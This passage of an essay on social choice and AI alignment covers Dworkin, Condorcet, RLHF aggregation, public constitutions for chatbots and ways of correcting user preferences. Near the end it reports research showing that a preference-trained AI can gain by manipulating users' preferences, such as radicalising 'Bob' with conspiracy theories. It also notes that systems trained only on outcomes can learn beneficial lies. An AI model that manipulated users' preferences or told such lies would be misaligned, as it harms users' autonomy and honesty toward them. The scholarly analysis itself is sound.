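The objections so far concern who may vote and what the vote may decide. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), questioned what a vote counts. He distinguished a person's preferences about what she will have or do herself from her "external preferences" about what other people will have or do. He objected to counting external preferences when someone justifies a law by saying that it satisfies more preferences than any alternative.

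In Dworkin's example, a community has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. He argued that if their wishes count, each swimmer benefits twice, from his own preference and from that of his admirers. The theatregoers lose because fewer outsiders approve of them, even though as many people may want to use the theatre as the pool.

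Suppose a town of 100 voters decides whether to ban a minaret on its existing mosque.

| What the vote expresses | For the ban | Against the ban |
|---|---|---|
| A preference about the voter's own life (her view from the window, or the mosque where she prays) | 18 | 25 |
| A preference about how others live (Muslims should not have a minaret, or should have one) | 40 | 17 |
| Total | 58 | 42 |

The ban passes by 58 votes to 42. If the town removes external preferences from both sides, the ban fails by 25 votes to 18. Most of its support comes from people who would rarely see the minaret.

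Hart answered in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that nobody in such a count votes twice, since each of the 40 counts once, just like each of the 25. He was right about the arithmetic. But Dworkin can still say that the total of 58 is misleading if people read it as the number whose own lives the ban would improve, because that number is at most 18.

Dworkin thought individual rights were the practical remedy. If a constitution protects religious buildings from discrimination, hostility to a religion can't decide the matter, and nobody needs to work out each voter's motives. He didn't propose that officials discard some ballots, which they couldn't do reliably because the two kinds of preference are often mixed. A woman who dislikes the view of a minaret, for example, might enjoy the same tower on a church.

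The usual reply is that most political opinions concern other people. A childless man who votes for better schools wants something for other people's children. In the Swiss referendum of 1971, only men could vote on whether women should have the vote, so every yes vote concerned somebody else's rights. A rule that excluded all such votes would have left almost none to count. It would also favour selfish voters over public-spirited ones, which seems the wrong way round.

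Dworkin has an answer to this, though it narrows his proposal. Many of the men in 1971 were making a moral judgement that women were entitled to vote, not saying that they would enjoy a world in which women voted. His objection applies to wishes that are counted as benefits to the people who have them. But some of the 40 in the town will say that they are making a judgement too, perhaps that a minaret is a claim to political power. To answer them, we have to do more than sort votes by whether they concern other people. We have to ask whether the claim is true and whether they apply the same standard to church towers, which is close to Dworkin's own test for a moral position. A bare wish that Muslims should go without something fails both that test and the sorting of votes, and it is a poor reason for a law however many people share it.

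### Whether majorities tend to be right

A fair procedure would be easier to accept if it also tended to produce correct answers. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought majority voting did, at least when citizens asked what the common good required. He wrote in 1762 that being outvoted on such a question would prove only that he had been mistaken. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and philosopher, worked out conditions under which a majority is likely to be right.

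Condorcet's jury theorem applies to an odd number of people who vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each person has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and that the votes are independent. Independence here means that once we know which option is correct, knowing how one person voted doesn't help us predict how anyone else voted. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

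If three voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.166. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.408. The majority is therefore right about 57 per cent of the time. For *n* voters, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) for every *k* that makes a majority, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. With 1,005 voters, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If each voter were right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time.

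Shared upbringing can undermine the assumption of independence. Suppose the 1,005 voters belong to five communities of 201 people, and everyone in a community learned the same view from the same teachers and so votes the same way. Each community is right with probability 0.55. The vote then reflects only five independent opinions, and the majority is right only if at least three of them are. The probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct communities are 0.337, 0.206 and 0.050, so the majority has about a 59 per cent chance of being right.

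| Equal blocs among the 1,005 voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 15 | 65% |
| 201 | 92% |
| 1,005 (everyone independent) | 99.9% |

Adding more people to the same five communities doesn't improve the result. Real communities are never this uniform, so 59 per cent is an extreme case. But if many voters follow their party's leaders, as Lovett suspects, a national election may contain far fewer independent opinions than ballots.

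The minaret vote shows that the simple theorem can't describe every electorate. In Geneva about 60 per cent of voters rejected the ban, and in Appenzell Innerrhoden 71 per cent approved it. If voters in both cantons had been independent and slightly better than chance at judging whether the ban was right, both majorities would almost certainly have been correct. They gave opposite answers to the same question, so the assumptions must have failed in at least one canton. The theorem also requires a correct answer, so it doesn't apply if the two cantons were expressing different preferences about which neither could be mistaken.

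Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), examine how much of Condorcet's result still holds when votes have common causes. They treat the common causes as part of the problem the voters face. Voters who read the same newspapers and went to similar schools are not independent in Condorcet's sense, but they may be independent once we hold those influences fixed and only each person's own way of dealing with them remains.

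This makes independence more plausible but competence harder to assume. Most people who use the shared evidence will probably be right on questions where it points towards the truth, but each person is more likely to be wrong where it is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that voters face helpful circumstances more often than equally misleading ones. They show that a larger group is then at least as reliable as a smaller one, but that as the group grows, its reliability approaches the proportion of questions on which the shared evidence is helpful rather than certainty.

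For example, suppose the evidence is helpful on three questions out of four, and each voter is right on those 60 per cent of the time. On the fourth it misleads people, and each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time. Overall, each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the same figure as before. A majority of 1,005 such voters is right on nearly all of the questions where the evidence helps and wrong on nearly all of those where it misleads, so it is right about 75 per cent of the time. That is better than one voter and much better than five uniform communities, but it is far below 99.9 per cent, and no increase in turnout would raise it above 75.

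The result gives some reason to trust majorities on questions where people's shared sources are good. But it doesn't support Rousseau's view that an outvoted person must have been mistaken. He may have lost because his neighbours understood the question better, or because most of them had seen the same misleading poster. He can't learn which from a recount, but he sometimes can from evidence outside the shared sources. In Switzerland, he could have visited one of the four mosques that already had a minaret and asked the people who lived next door.

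## Language models trained on raters' choices and public votes

Companies that build AI chatbots also have to turn many people's opinions into one decision. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to continue text by practising on enormous amounts of it. It could continue a user's question in many ways, some useless or cruel, so the company trains it further to give answers people prefer. Those people disagree with one another and, like Swiss voters, they didn't choose the upbringing that shaped their preferences.

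### From comparisons to answers

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A company shows raters a question with two possible answers and asks which they prefer. It then trains a second program, called a reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how raters will choose. Finally, it tunes the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

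Suppose a user asks whether it is all right to fish on Sunday. Answer A advises against it, answer B says it is fine, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. For this to equal 0.6, the gap must be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

In the ideal case, tuning multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The company chooses β, which sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. If the two answers were equally likely before tuning, the odds of A afterwards are exp(0.41/β) to 1. With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model gives A 60 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, they are about 58 to 1, and it gives A about 98 per cent of the time.

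| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A (β = 1) | Model gives A (β = 0.5) | Model gives A (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Training a language model on raters' choices can turn a modest majority among the raters into nearly a rule for every user. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this method using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences. It reports that strong tuning can amplify majority views and make a model's answers less varied.

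A vote on a law also gives the majority its whole way, but that is hard to avoid because the village must either ban Sunday fishing or allow it. A model can give different answers to different people, so a company that sets β low is choosing to let the majority win nearly every time. But matching the raters' proportions isn't always better. If 40 per cent of raters wrongly believed a poisonous mushroom was safe, nobody would want the model to call it safe 40 per cent of the time.

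The result also depends on the model's advice before tuning. If it originally advised against Sunday fishing one time in ten, then tuning with β = 1 would raise that to only 14 per cent, even though most raters preferred that advice. With β = 0.1 the figure would be 87 per cent. A higher β, which makes the tuning gentler, therefore leaves more influence with the people who wrote the text the model first learned from, who were also shaped by their upbringing.

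The reward model also doesn't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. The fitted gap is 0.41 whether the 60 per cent came from 100 raters who all leaned slightly towards A, or from 60 who were sure of A and 40 who were sure of B. Halpern and colleagues explain that the method treats conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared judgement. This is reasonable when raters are careless or misread an answer, but it misdescribes the 40 villagers who fish on Sundays, because they aren't trying to agree with their neighbours and failing.

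### Which voting rule the training uses

Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for each answer, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random rater prefers an answer to a randomly chosen rival. When there are more than two answers, the top-ranked one may therefore not be the majority's first choice.

Suppose the question about Sunday fishing now has three possible answers. Answer A advises against fishing. Answer B sets out both views and leaves the decision to the user. Answer C says fishing is fine and calls people who object superstitious. Of 100 raters, 60 rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

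| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 20% | 0 |

The reward model would score B, the compromise, highest, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A. This protects the minority better than an ordinary vote does. But Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce each comparison to a single label that records only which answer most raters preferred. A reward model fitted to those labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, so A comes first. How developers clean the data therefore determines whether the majority gets its favourite or has to accept a compromise.

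The choice of answers to show raters can also change the result. Suppose the company had sampled four versions of B that differ only in wording, and raters were evenly split between them. Each version would win only half its comparisons with the other three, so its Borda score would fall to 58 per cent. A's would stay at 60, so A would win without any rater changing her mind. Researchers have proposed giving near-copies less weight, but somebody must then decide which answers are near-copies.

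Comparisons also leave out how much people care. As Halpern and colleagues explain, one comparison from each rater isn't enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split and feels strongly. A count of which answer people prefer would therefore miss the kind of misery that Hart wanted lawmakers to consider. Under some conditions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one gives enough information to account for how strongly people feel.

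Some researchers want to train the model directly on raters' comparisons between answers, without scores. They want it to learn a "maximal lottery", a random mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. This resolves cycles, where most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, by spreading the choices over all three. Its guarantee against large losses in total welfare is the best that anonymous comparisons allow. But when one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks that answer, which does not help a consistent minority. It would give A every time in both Sunday examples.

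Other proposals drop the single score for everyone. A company can fit separate reward models to different groups of raters and show the user several answers, pick the one that suits her stated views, or vary the answers at random. It can also adapt the model to each user, but Halpern and colleagues warn that this adaptation may narrow what people hear and reinforce what they already believe. A villager whose chatbot has learned that he disapproves of Sunday fishing might never hear the argument for it, which is the opposite of what Mill wanted from free discussion.

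### A public constitution for a chatbot

By 2023 the AI company Anthropic was training its Claude models with a "constitution", a written list of principles used to judge which of two answers is better. That year Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment that replaced the company's list with one from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's policy memo on the experiment, acknowledged that a small number of developers mainly set the values of AI models and that the public had little say.

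For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The invitation was to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The researchers supplied 21 short statements to start with, seven of them modelled on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants voted on statements and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

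Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. This was sensible, but it was the developers' decision rather than the public's.

Huang and colleagues chose among the remaining statements with a measure designed to prevent a tyranny of the majority. Software grouped participants with similar voting records, which produced two groups. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. They took the statements with the highest products until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at about 0.72.

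Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300. If 95 per cent of the larger group and half of the smaller one support a statement, about 82 per cent of participants support it, but it scores 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, and fails. A statement that 88 per cent of each group supports scores 0.77 and passes. A majority has a much harder time winning under this rule than in a Swiss referendum, since the smaller group can block what the larger one wants.

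However, it protects only the groups that the software finds. If a minority as small as Switzerland's Muslims, about one person in twenty, were spread evenly across both groups and all its members rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

The constitution left out divisive statements. This does not ensure neutrality, because users will still ask about the subjects those statements covered, and the model's answers will depend on its other principles and the rest of its training. The experiment gives some evidence of this. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, and both reflected liberal American opinion better than conservative opinion, to about the same relative degree, so consulting a representative sample of the public had not measurably changed the political slant.

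About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it did about as well as the model trained on Anthropic's constitution on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias on all nine social characteristics the researchers tested, including age, religion and disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. People who chatted with both models found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, so it's hard to say how much influence the 1,002 participants had.

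One principle from the public is that the model should not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Huang and colleagues recognised it as a law for robots that Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction. Whoever submitted it had presumably picked it up from a book or a film. That source is a good reason to check the principle, since Asimov's plots often depend on his laws going wrong, but it is not a reason to discard it, as the control version would.

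### OpenAI's survey and its final say

In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported on a larger study of whether the public agreed with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, all of whom could read English. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants didn't read or vote on the Model Spec itself.

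OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI admits that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec, so the agreement may partly reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than the Model Spec's content.

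Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company reviewed internally. The researchers worked only with preferences that participants broadly shared and left disagreements among participants for future research. They didn't ask participants whether the proposals captured what they meant. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its guidance on political content for a broad audience. OpenAI did not adopt two changes that participants favoured, which would have allowed political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for consenting adults.

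OpenAI had reason to be cautious about the first of these. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and someone who sees nothing wrong with a single tailored political message may not have considered what happens when a company produces millions of them. Those effects, like a shortage of fish in the lake, could justify a rule no matter how many people objected. But rejecting the change meant that the participants were only advisers, whereas the Swiss government had to accept the minaret vote even though it also thought the voters were making a mistake.

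OpenAI has since said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in public feedback of this kind. It also conceded in its 2025 report that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy, because people find the automated parts hard to interpret.

### Changing the public to change the model

If a model follows the public's values, anyone who can change those values can also change how the model behaves. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that research on AI ethics had mostly overlooked this. A designer who wants an AI system to follow society's values has to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Each of these decisions can be manipulated. For example, a company could consult only people likely to agree with it, or ask loaded questions.

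Outsiders can also influence the system indirectly by changing society. Baum's examples range from advertising and disinformation to forced assimilation and mass killing. He points out that Indigenous peoples would be a much larger share of the population of the Americas if colonisers had not killed so many of them. A system that gives equal weight to everyone now alive would give less weight to Indigenous values because of those killings.

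Strong tuning makes influence over raters more valuable. If a campaign reduces support for answer A from 60 to 40 per cent of raters, the model's use of A also falls by 20 points with β = 1, but from 98 to 2 per cent with β = 0.1. The campaign has to succeed before the company collects its data, because a trained model doesn't reflect later changes in opinion until someone retrains it.

Like the inheritance laws, a model could also help create the majority that supports it, even if nobody plans this. If millions of people ask it about Sunday fishing and it nearly always advises against fishing then, some of them may come to agree, and some of those may become raters for the next model.

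Baum's definition of manipulation covers ethics teaching, which he thinks is usually good. It would also cover the Sunday schools of the 60 villagers and the politics lessons in Chinese high schools. Someone has to decide which influences are acceptable, and Baum argues that the public's combined values can't be used to set that standard, because the standard helps determine what those values are. This is a serious problem for a company that hopes to avoid moral choices by deferring to the public. It doesn't show that the company should ignore the public, since upbringing and environment shaped its employees' opinions too.

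Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under their assumptions, a voting rule that picks one participant at random and follows her preferences gives people no incentive to lie about what they want. It would also give a 40 per cent minority a 40 per cent chance of getting its way. But it doesn't protect against a campaign that has changed what people sincerely want.

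### Whether the argument about law applies

The argument from upbringing is about coercion, and a chatbot that advises against Sunday fishing doesn't coerce anyone, because the user can ignore it, ask a friend or try another company's chatbot. If a model's answers are only a product that people can accept or reject, its maker needs no more public permission than a newspaper needs for its editorials.

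This reply is convincing for much of what people ask chatbots. It would be more convincing if users had many alternatives, but only a few companies supply the leading models. Switching helps a user who dislikes one company's decisions, but not a user who dislikes something all the companies do, perhaps because they consulted similar raters. Even this is closer to the social pressure that Mill wanted to limit than to coercion in the ordinary sense.

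The reply fails when a model makes decisions about people who aren't its users. Companies also sell agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. If a hospital used one to rank patients for a kidney transplant, or a landlord used one to choose tenants, the patients and applicants could not escape the result by switching to another chatbot. They may not have agreed to its use or even know about it. When a government uses such a system to decide whom to fine or detain, the coercion is as real as in the village, and the full argument applies.

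Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that training an AI system becomes a problem of social choice whenever its decisions affect more than one person. They propose maximising total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. For example, one policy might give 60 people 3 units of benefit each and take 2 units from each of 40 others, for a total gain of 100. Another might give the same 60 people 1 unit each and harm nobody, for a total gain of 60. A rule that nobody may lose more than 1 unit would require the second policy, despite its lower total. Such a limit works much like a constitutional right, and somebody has to set it before counting anyone's preferences.

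### Who the minority is

In the village, the 40 who lose the vote must also obey the law, but the 40 per cent of raters who preferred the other answer may never use the model. The model's users and anyone affected by its agents live with the result, and nearly all of them had no vote, including those who agree with the majority of raters. They resemble the foreign Muslims in Switzerland more than the French-speaking Swiss who voted against the minaret ban and lost.

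People who resemble few of the raters are the most likely to be overlooked. Anthropic's exercise left out everyone outside the United States and Americans who had not heard of generative AI. OpenAI's left out people who can't read English. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, point out that the people whose preferences train AI systems are commonly a self-selected sample. Recruiting more people in the same way would give a more precise estimate of what that part of society prefers, but it wouldn't remove the bias.

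Having one's preferences overlooked isn't always grounds for complaint. Someone who wants a chatbot to insult his neighbours can't complain merely because few raters share his taste. A person has a stronger complaint when a model is used to decide something about his own life, such as whether he gets a flat, by a standard that people like him had no part in setting.

### What a rater pool can claim

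Two of the three grounds for majority rule, that it satisfies more preferences and that it is more likely to be right, partly apply to a rater pool. The third, that it gives each person an equal say, applies very little.

Raters are probably a good guide to what users want when tastes are widely shared, such as the preference for clear and polite answers. But a rater usually judges an answer to a question that somebody else asked, so her choice may express what she wants other people to read. The Stanford course slides *Whose Preferences?* use Amartya Sen's word "nosy" for such preferences, which resemble the external preferences that Ronald Dworkin didn't want to count. A participant in OpenAI's survey who ranked a refusal above an erotic story might have meant that she didn't want the story or that nobody should have it, and her ranking would be the same either way. Since a model can give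 one user the story and another a refusal, a company often doesn't need to know which answer the majority prefers.

Raters have the strongest claim to be right when they can check an answer, such as a sum or a train timetable, or when they have relevant experience. Their claim is weaker on moral questions, where the votes of raters with similar backgrounds are unlikely to be independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires. The debunking version applies to these raters much as it applies to the 60 villagers. If most raters dislike an answer about Sunday, and raters from other homes would have liked it, the company has reason to be less confident in the result. It could ask raters for their reasons, as OpenAI did, and see whether those reasons would persuade anyone else.

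A claim to an equal say requires everyone affected to have equal influence over the decision. Huang and colleagues correctly say that each of their participants had the same ability to vote and propose statements, but there were only 1,002 participants. One could defend a sample that small as people defend juries, on the ground that everyone had the same chance of being picked. That defence would require a random draw from everyone affected, which neither company made. It would also require the result to bind the company, and OpenAI rejected proposals that its participants supported. OpenAI may have been right to reject them, but it has to defend those decisions on their merits and can't say that the public made them.

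## Proposals to correct people's preferences before an AI serves them

A company that doubts its raters' opinions could try to correct people's preferences before its AI system acts on them. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and some suggest that the system follow something other than preferences. The proposals differ most when a person's upbringing seems to have narrowed what they want.

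Suppose Ruth, who is 32, asks an AI assistant to help her plan the next ten years. Her parents taught her that a good wife doesn't take a paid job, and she tells the assistant that she doesn't want one. Her husband supports the family, and she has two children at school and no savings of her own. She is good with figures, and last year she turned down a neighbour's offer of part-time bookkeeping.

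Ruth may have adapted to the few options her parents left her, or she may simply like her life. Either way, she isn't asking anyone else to live as she does. The argument from upbringing is about coercion, so it doesn't count against her preference. Anyone who wants to correct her preference needs another reason, usually that the correction would be good for her, which comes close to paternalism.

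### What Ruth wants and what she would want

The simplest proposal is to serve the preference Ruth states. The assistant would plan around her husband's salary and wouldn't mention bookkeeping. The plan would follow Ruth's own judgement, although her parents had a large part in forming it, and the company wouldn't have to decide how wives should live. But the plan may fail by Ruth's own standards. If she cares most about her children's security and has never thought about what would happen if her husband died or left, she would probably want the assistant to ask about that.

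In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that a superhuman AI acting for all of humanity should serve people's corrected wishes. He didn't want its programmers to impose their own morality on everyone else. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together", and it would act where those predicted wishes agreed. He meant the last condition to correct for upbringing directly.

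An assistant that applied this idea to Ruth alone would plan around what she would want if she were better informed. The result depends on what the designers imagine her learning. If she learns how little many divorced women have to live on after years without paid work, the assistant may predict that she would take the job. If she hears from mothers who regret how little they saw of their children, it may predict that she would stay at home. All of this information could be true. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that preferences can't determine what counts as "full information", so someone, in this case the designer, has to bring in a value judgement from outside.

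Ruth can't check the prediction either. If the assistant told her the facts and asked again, she could answer for herself and object if she thought the facts were wrong or irrelevant.

### Principles, roles and reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel doubts that people will agree on one true moral theory. He looks for principles that people with different values could all accept as fair. They might already agree on some, such as human rights, or they might choose others if they didn't know their position in society.

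Ruth's mother and a feminist campaigner disagree about wives and paid work, but both might accept that an assistant shouldn't lie to Ruth or help anyone trap her at home. People who didn't know whether they would be born into Ruth's family might also want her to know her legal rights. The assistant would then help with the plan she asked for and explain those rights. In theory, everyone who would have to accept the principles makes the judgement, but in practice a developer has to guess what they would accept unless it asks them.

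*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says it is far from clear how to put such abstract principles into practice. It proposes that an AI system follow the norms of its role, as an accountant follows the norms of accountancy. On this account, a good assistant admits that it is unsure what a person wants and doesn't pretend to know which of two hard options is better. It helps the person make an informed choice and leaves room for their values to change, without manipulating them.

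The assistant would therefore draft Ruth's plan, point out that it depends on one income, and offer to show her a version in which she earns something herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate these norms. But people's ideas of a role come from their upbringing too. In 1955 many people would have said that a good assistant should not suggest a job to a married woman, and a negotiation held then might well have produced that norm.

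Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent the reasons behind a choice. They observe that someone may put her career before her relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and a record of her choices would look the same either way. Ruth's refusal of the bookkeeping job could also have different reasons, so the assistant would ask her about it. If she says that she wants to be there when her children come home, the plan should serve that value, perhaps with work during school hours or no work at all. If she says that her mother would be ashamed of her, the assistant would ask whether she agrees with her mother.

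Ruth makes the main judgement here, but the designers decide what counts as a value and what counts as pressure. Respect for parents is a value in many families, so the two are hard to separate. Ruth may also reflect on her mother's view and endorse it because her mother taught her to. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such approaches are still mostly theoretical.

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) are less willing to start from what people value, arguing that even coherent, locally accepted values often damage the societies that hold them. They would train every AI system to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it vary with local values only once it meets those standards. They think these standards match what people say they want from AI, even though people often reward flattery when they rate its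 answers.

This would mostly correct the assistant's answer rather than Ruth's preference. Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's own goal, and they treat the choice between contested goals as a matter of legitimate disagreement. Ruth would decide what to aim for, and the developers would decide what the assistant owes her as it helps. If she wants security without a job, the assistant must tell her how risky that is, even if she would rate a reassuring answer more highly. It also must not exaggerate the danger to frighten her into bookkeeping. Kazeev and Phan warn that a system trained only for good outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies, so they treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can outweigh.

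Under most of these proposals, the assistant would tell Ruth that her plan relies on one income and then help her with it. The proposals would lead to different behavior if she replied, "Please don't mention jobs again." An assistant that served her stated preference would stop for good. One that followed the norms of its role would probably stop too, but might raise the subject again if her husband lost his job. One that served the preferences Ruth would have if she were better informed could keep raising it for ten years if it predicted that she would be grateful in the end. This last result is the most worrying, because nothing the actual Ruth said could make the assistant stop.

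### Justifying the values an AI receives

Evolution, like upbringing, is a source of people's values that they didn't choose. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024), Michael Dale and Bradford Saad ask what follows for AI if evolution gave people their values for reasons unconnected with whether those values are correct. They argue that this makes it harder to say what an AI system should be aligned with, restricts which answers are acceptable, and creates problems for technical methods that learn values from people.

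For example, evolution favoured parents who cared far more about their own children than about strangers. An AI that learned from human behaviour would pick up this partiality whether or not it is justified. But Ruth's love for her children has the same origin, and an AI that discarded every value with an evolutionary explanation would have very little left to help her with.

Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views share influence over the AI as parties share power in a legislature. Someone would still have to decide how much influence each view gets, but evidence that a view has a suspect origin could reduce its share without eliminating it. This fits Vavova's advice that such evidence should usually make people less confident in a belief without making them abandon it.

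Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), distinguish two reasons a person might have to accept an AI system's answer to a controversial moral question. One is that the answer is likely to be correct. The other is political, and could persuade her to accept an answer she thinks is mistaken, as a fair vote might. They conclude that crowdsourced moral judgements, training on raters' choices, and written constitutions provide neither reason where people reasonably disagree.

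If an assistant told Ruth that wives ought to earn their own money, the company could not justify this to her just by saying that most raters agreed, since the raters may have had similar upbringings and may have included nobody like her. Schuster and Kilov regard this problem as unsolved. The problem is less serious if the assistant gives Ruth facts she can check and leaves the moral question to her. But some users will ask what they ought to do, and even refusing to answer may suggest that the question is a matter of taste.

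### The developers' own upbringing

The main objection to correcting preferences is that it gives developers a power that the argument from upbringing denies to majorities. If 60 villagers may not overrule 40 because of opinions they formed in childhood, a few hundred employees of an AI company seem to have even less right to overrule Ruth. The employees didn't choose their upbringing either, and nobody elected them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that people who create technologies shape the options available to others. A company that decided wives should have jobs could build that view into millions of conversations at once.

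In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) accepts part of the case for correcting preferences. He argues that preferences are evidence about what an AI should do but can't be the final standard. He also warns that a model may adopt a contested morality and present it as neutral reason. Ruth might not notice that the assistant's ideas about a successful life came from a particular group of people.

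Yudkowsky answered that programmers should choose only the process of correction, not its result. But in Ruth's case the result depends heavily on details of the process, such as which facts she learns. Another answer is that designers can't avoid influencing her, because the assistant has to say something. This has the same weakness as the claim that someone must form children's values. Although the assistant has to make a first suggestion, it can easily avoid repeating it after Ruth refuses.

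A better approach is for developers to correct Ruth's factual errors but not her conclusions. She can check a claim about her pension, but not a claim that a wiser Ruth would want a job. A company that gives her accurate information and then does what she asks has much less power over her than a majority that passes a law. The rule against beneficial lies prevents the company from deceiving her into a choice it has no right to impose.

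The company still chooses which facts to mention. It can publish its rules so that outsiders can criticise them, and consult both women who live as Ruth does and women who have left such families. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the judgments of those whom the harm would affect most when deciding which answers are harmful. Kazeev and Phan object to relying on negotiation alone, since people with bad values may agree on bad rules. That danger is real, but it better supports setting a few fixed limits than letting the company decide everything.

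None of this helps if the system decides for Ruth. If a welfare office used an AI agent that stopped her payments because a better-informed Ruth would look for work, she would lose income for not acting on a wish she had never had. The office would need to justify that, and a prediction of what she would want if she knew more does not justify it.

### When a system gains by changing preferences

The proposals so far have the assistant find Ruth's preferences and then serve or correct them. But ten years of conversations may also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why a system trained to satisfy preferences may gain by changing them. In its example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one displeases him but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and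 he enjoys the ones that follow. The system's score at each step depends on what Bob wants at that moment. If leaving him alone scores 0, the two policies compare as follows over three steps.

| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Bob alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |

This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person would be more satisfied on average in the long run after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause it.

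The same incentive could lead Ruth's assistant to push her toward paid work or away from it. If she wanted a job and there were few nearby, a system scored on her satisfaction might score higher by persuading her that she was happier at home. If employers were short of bookkeepers, it might score higher by persuading her to want the work. Making the system plan less far ahead removes only some of these incentives. Clickbait, for example, attracts readers now but makes them trust the site less later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

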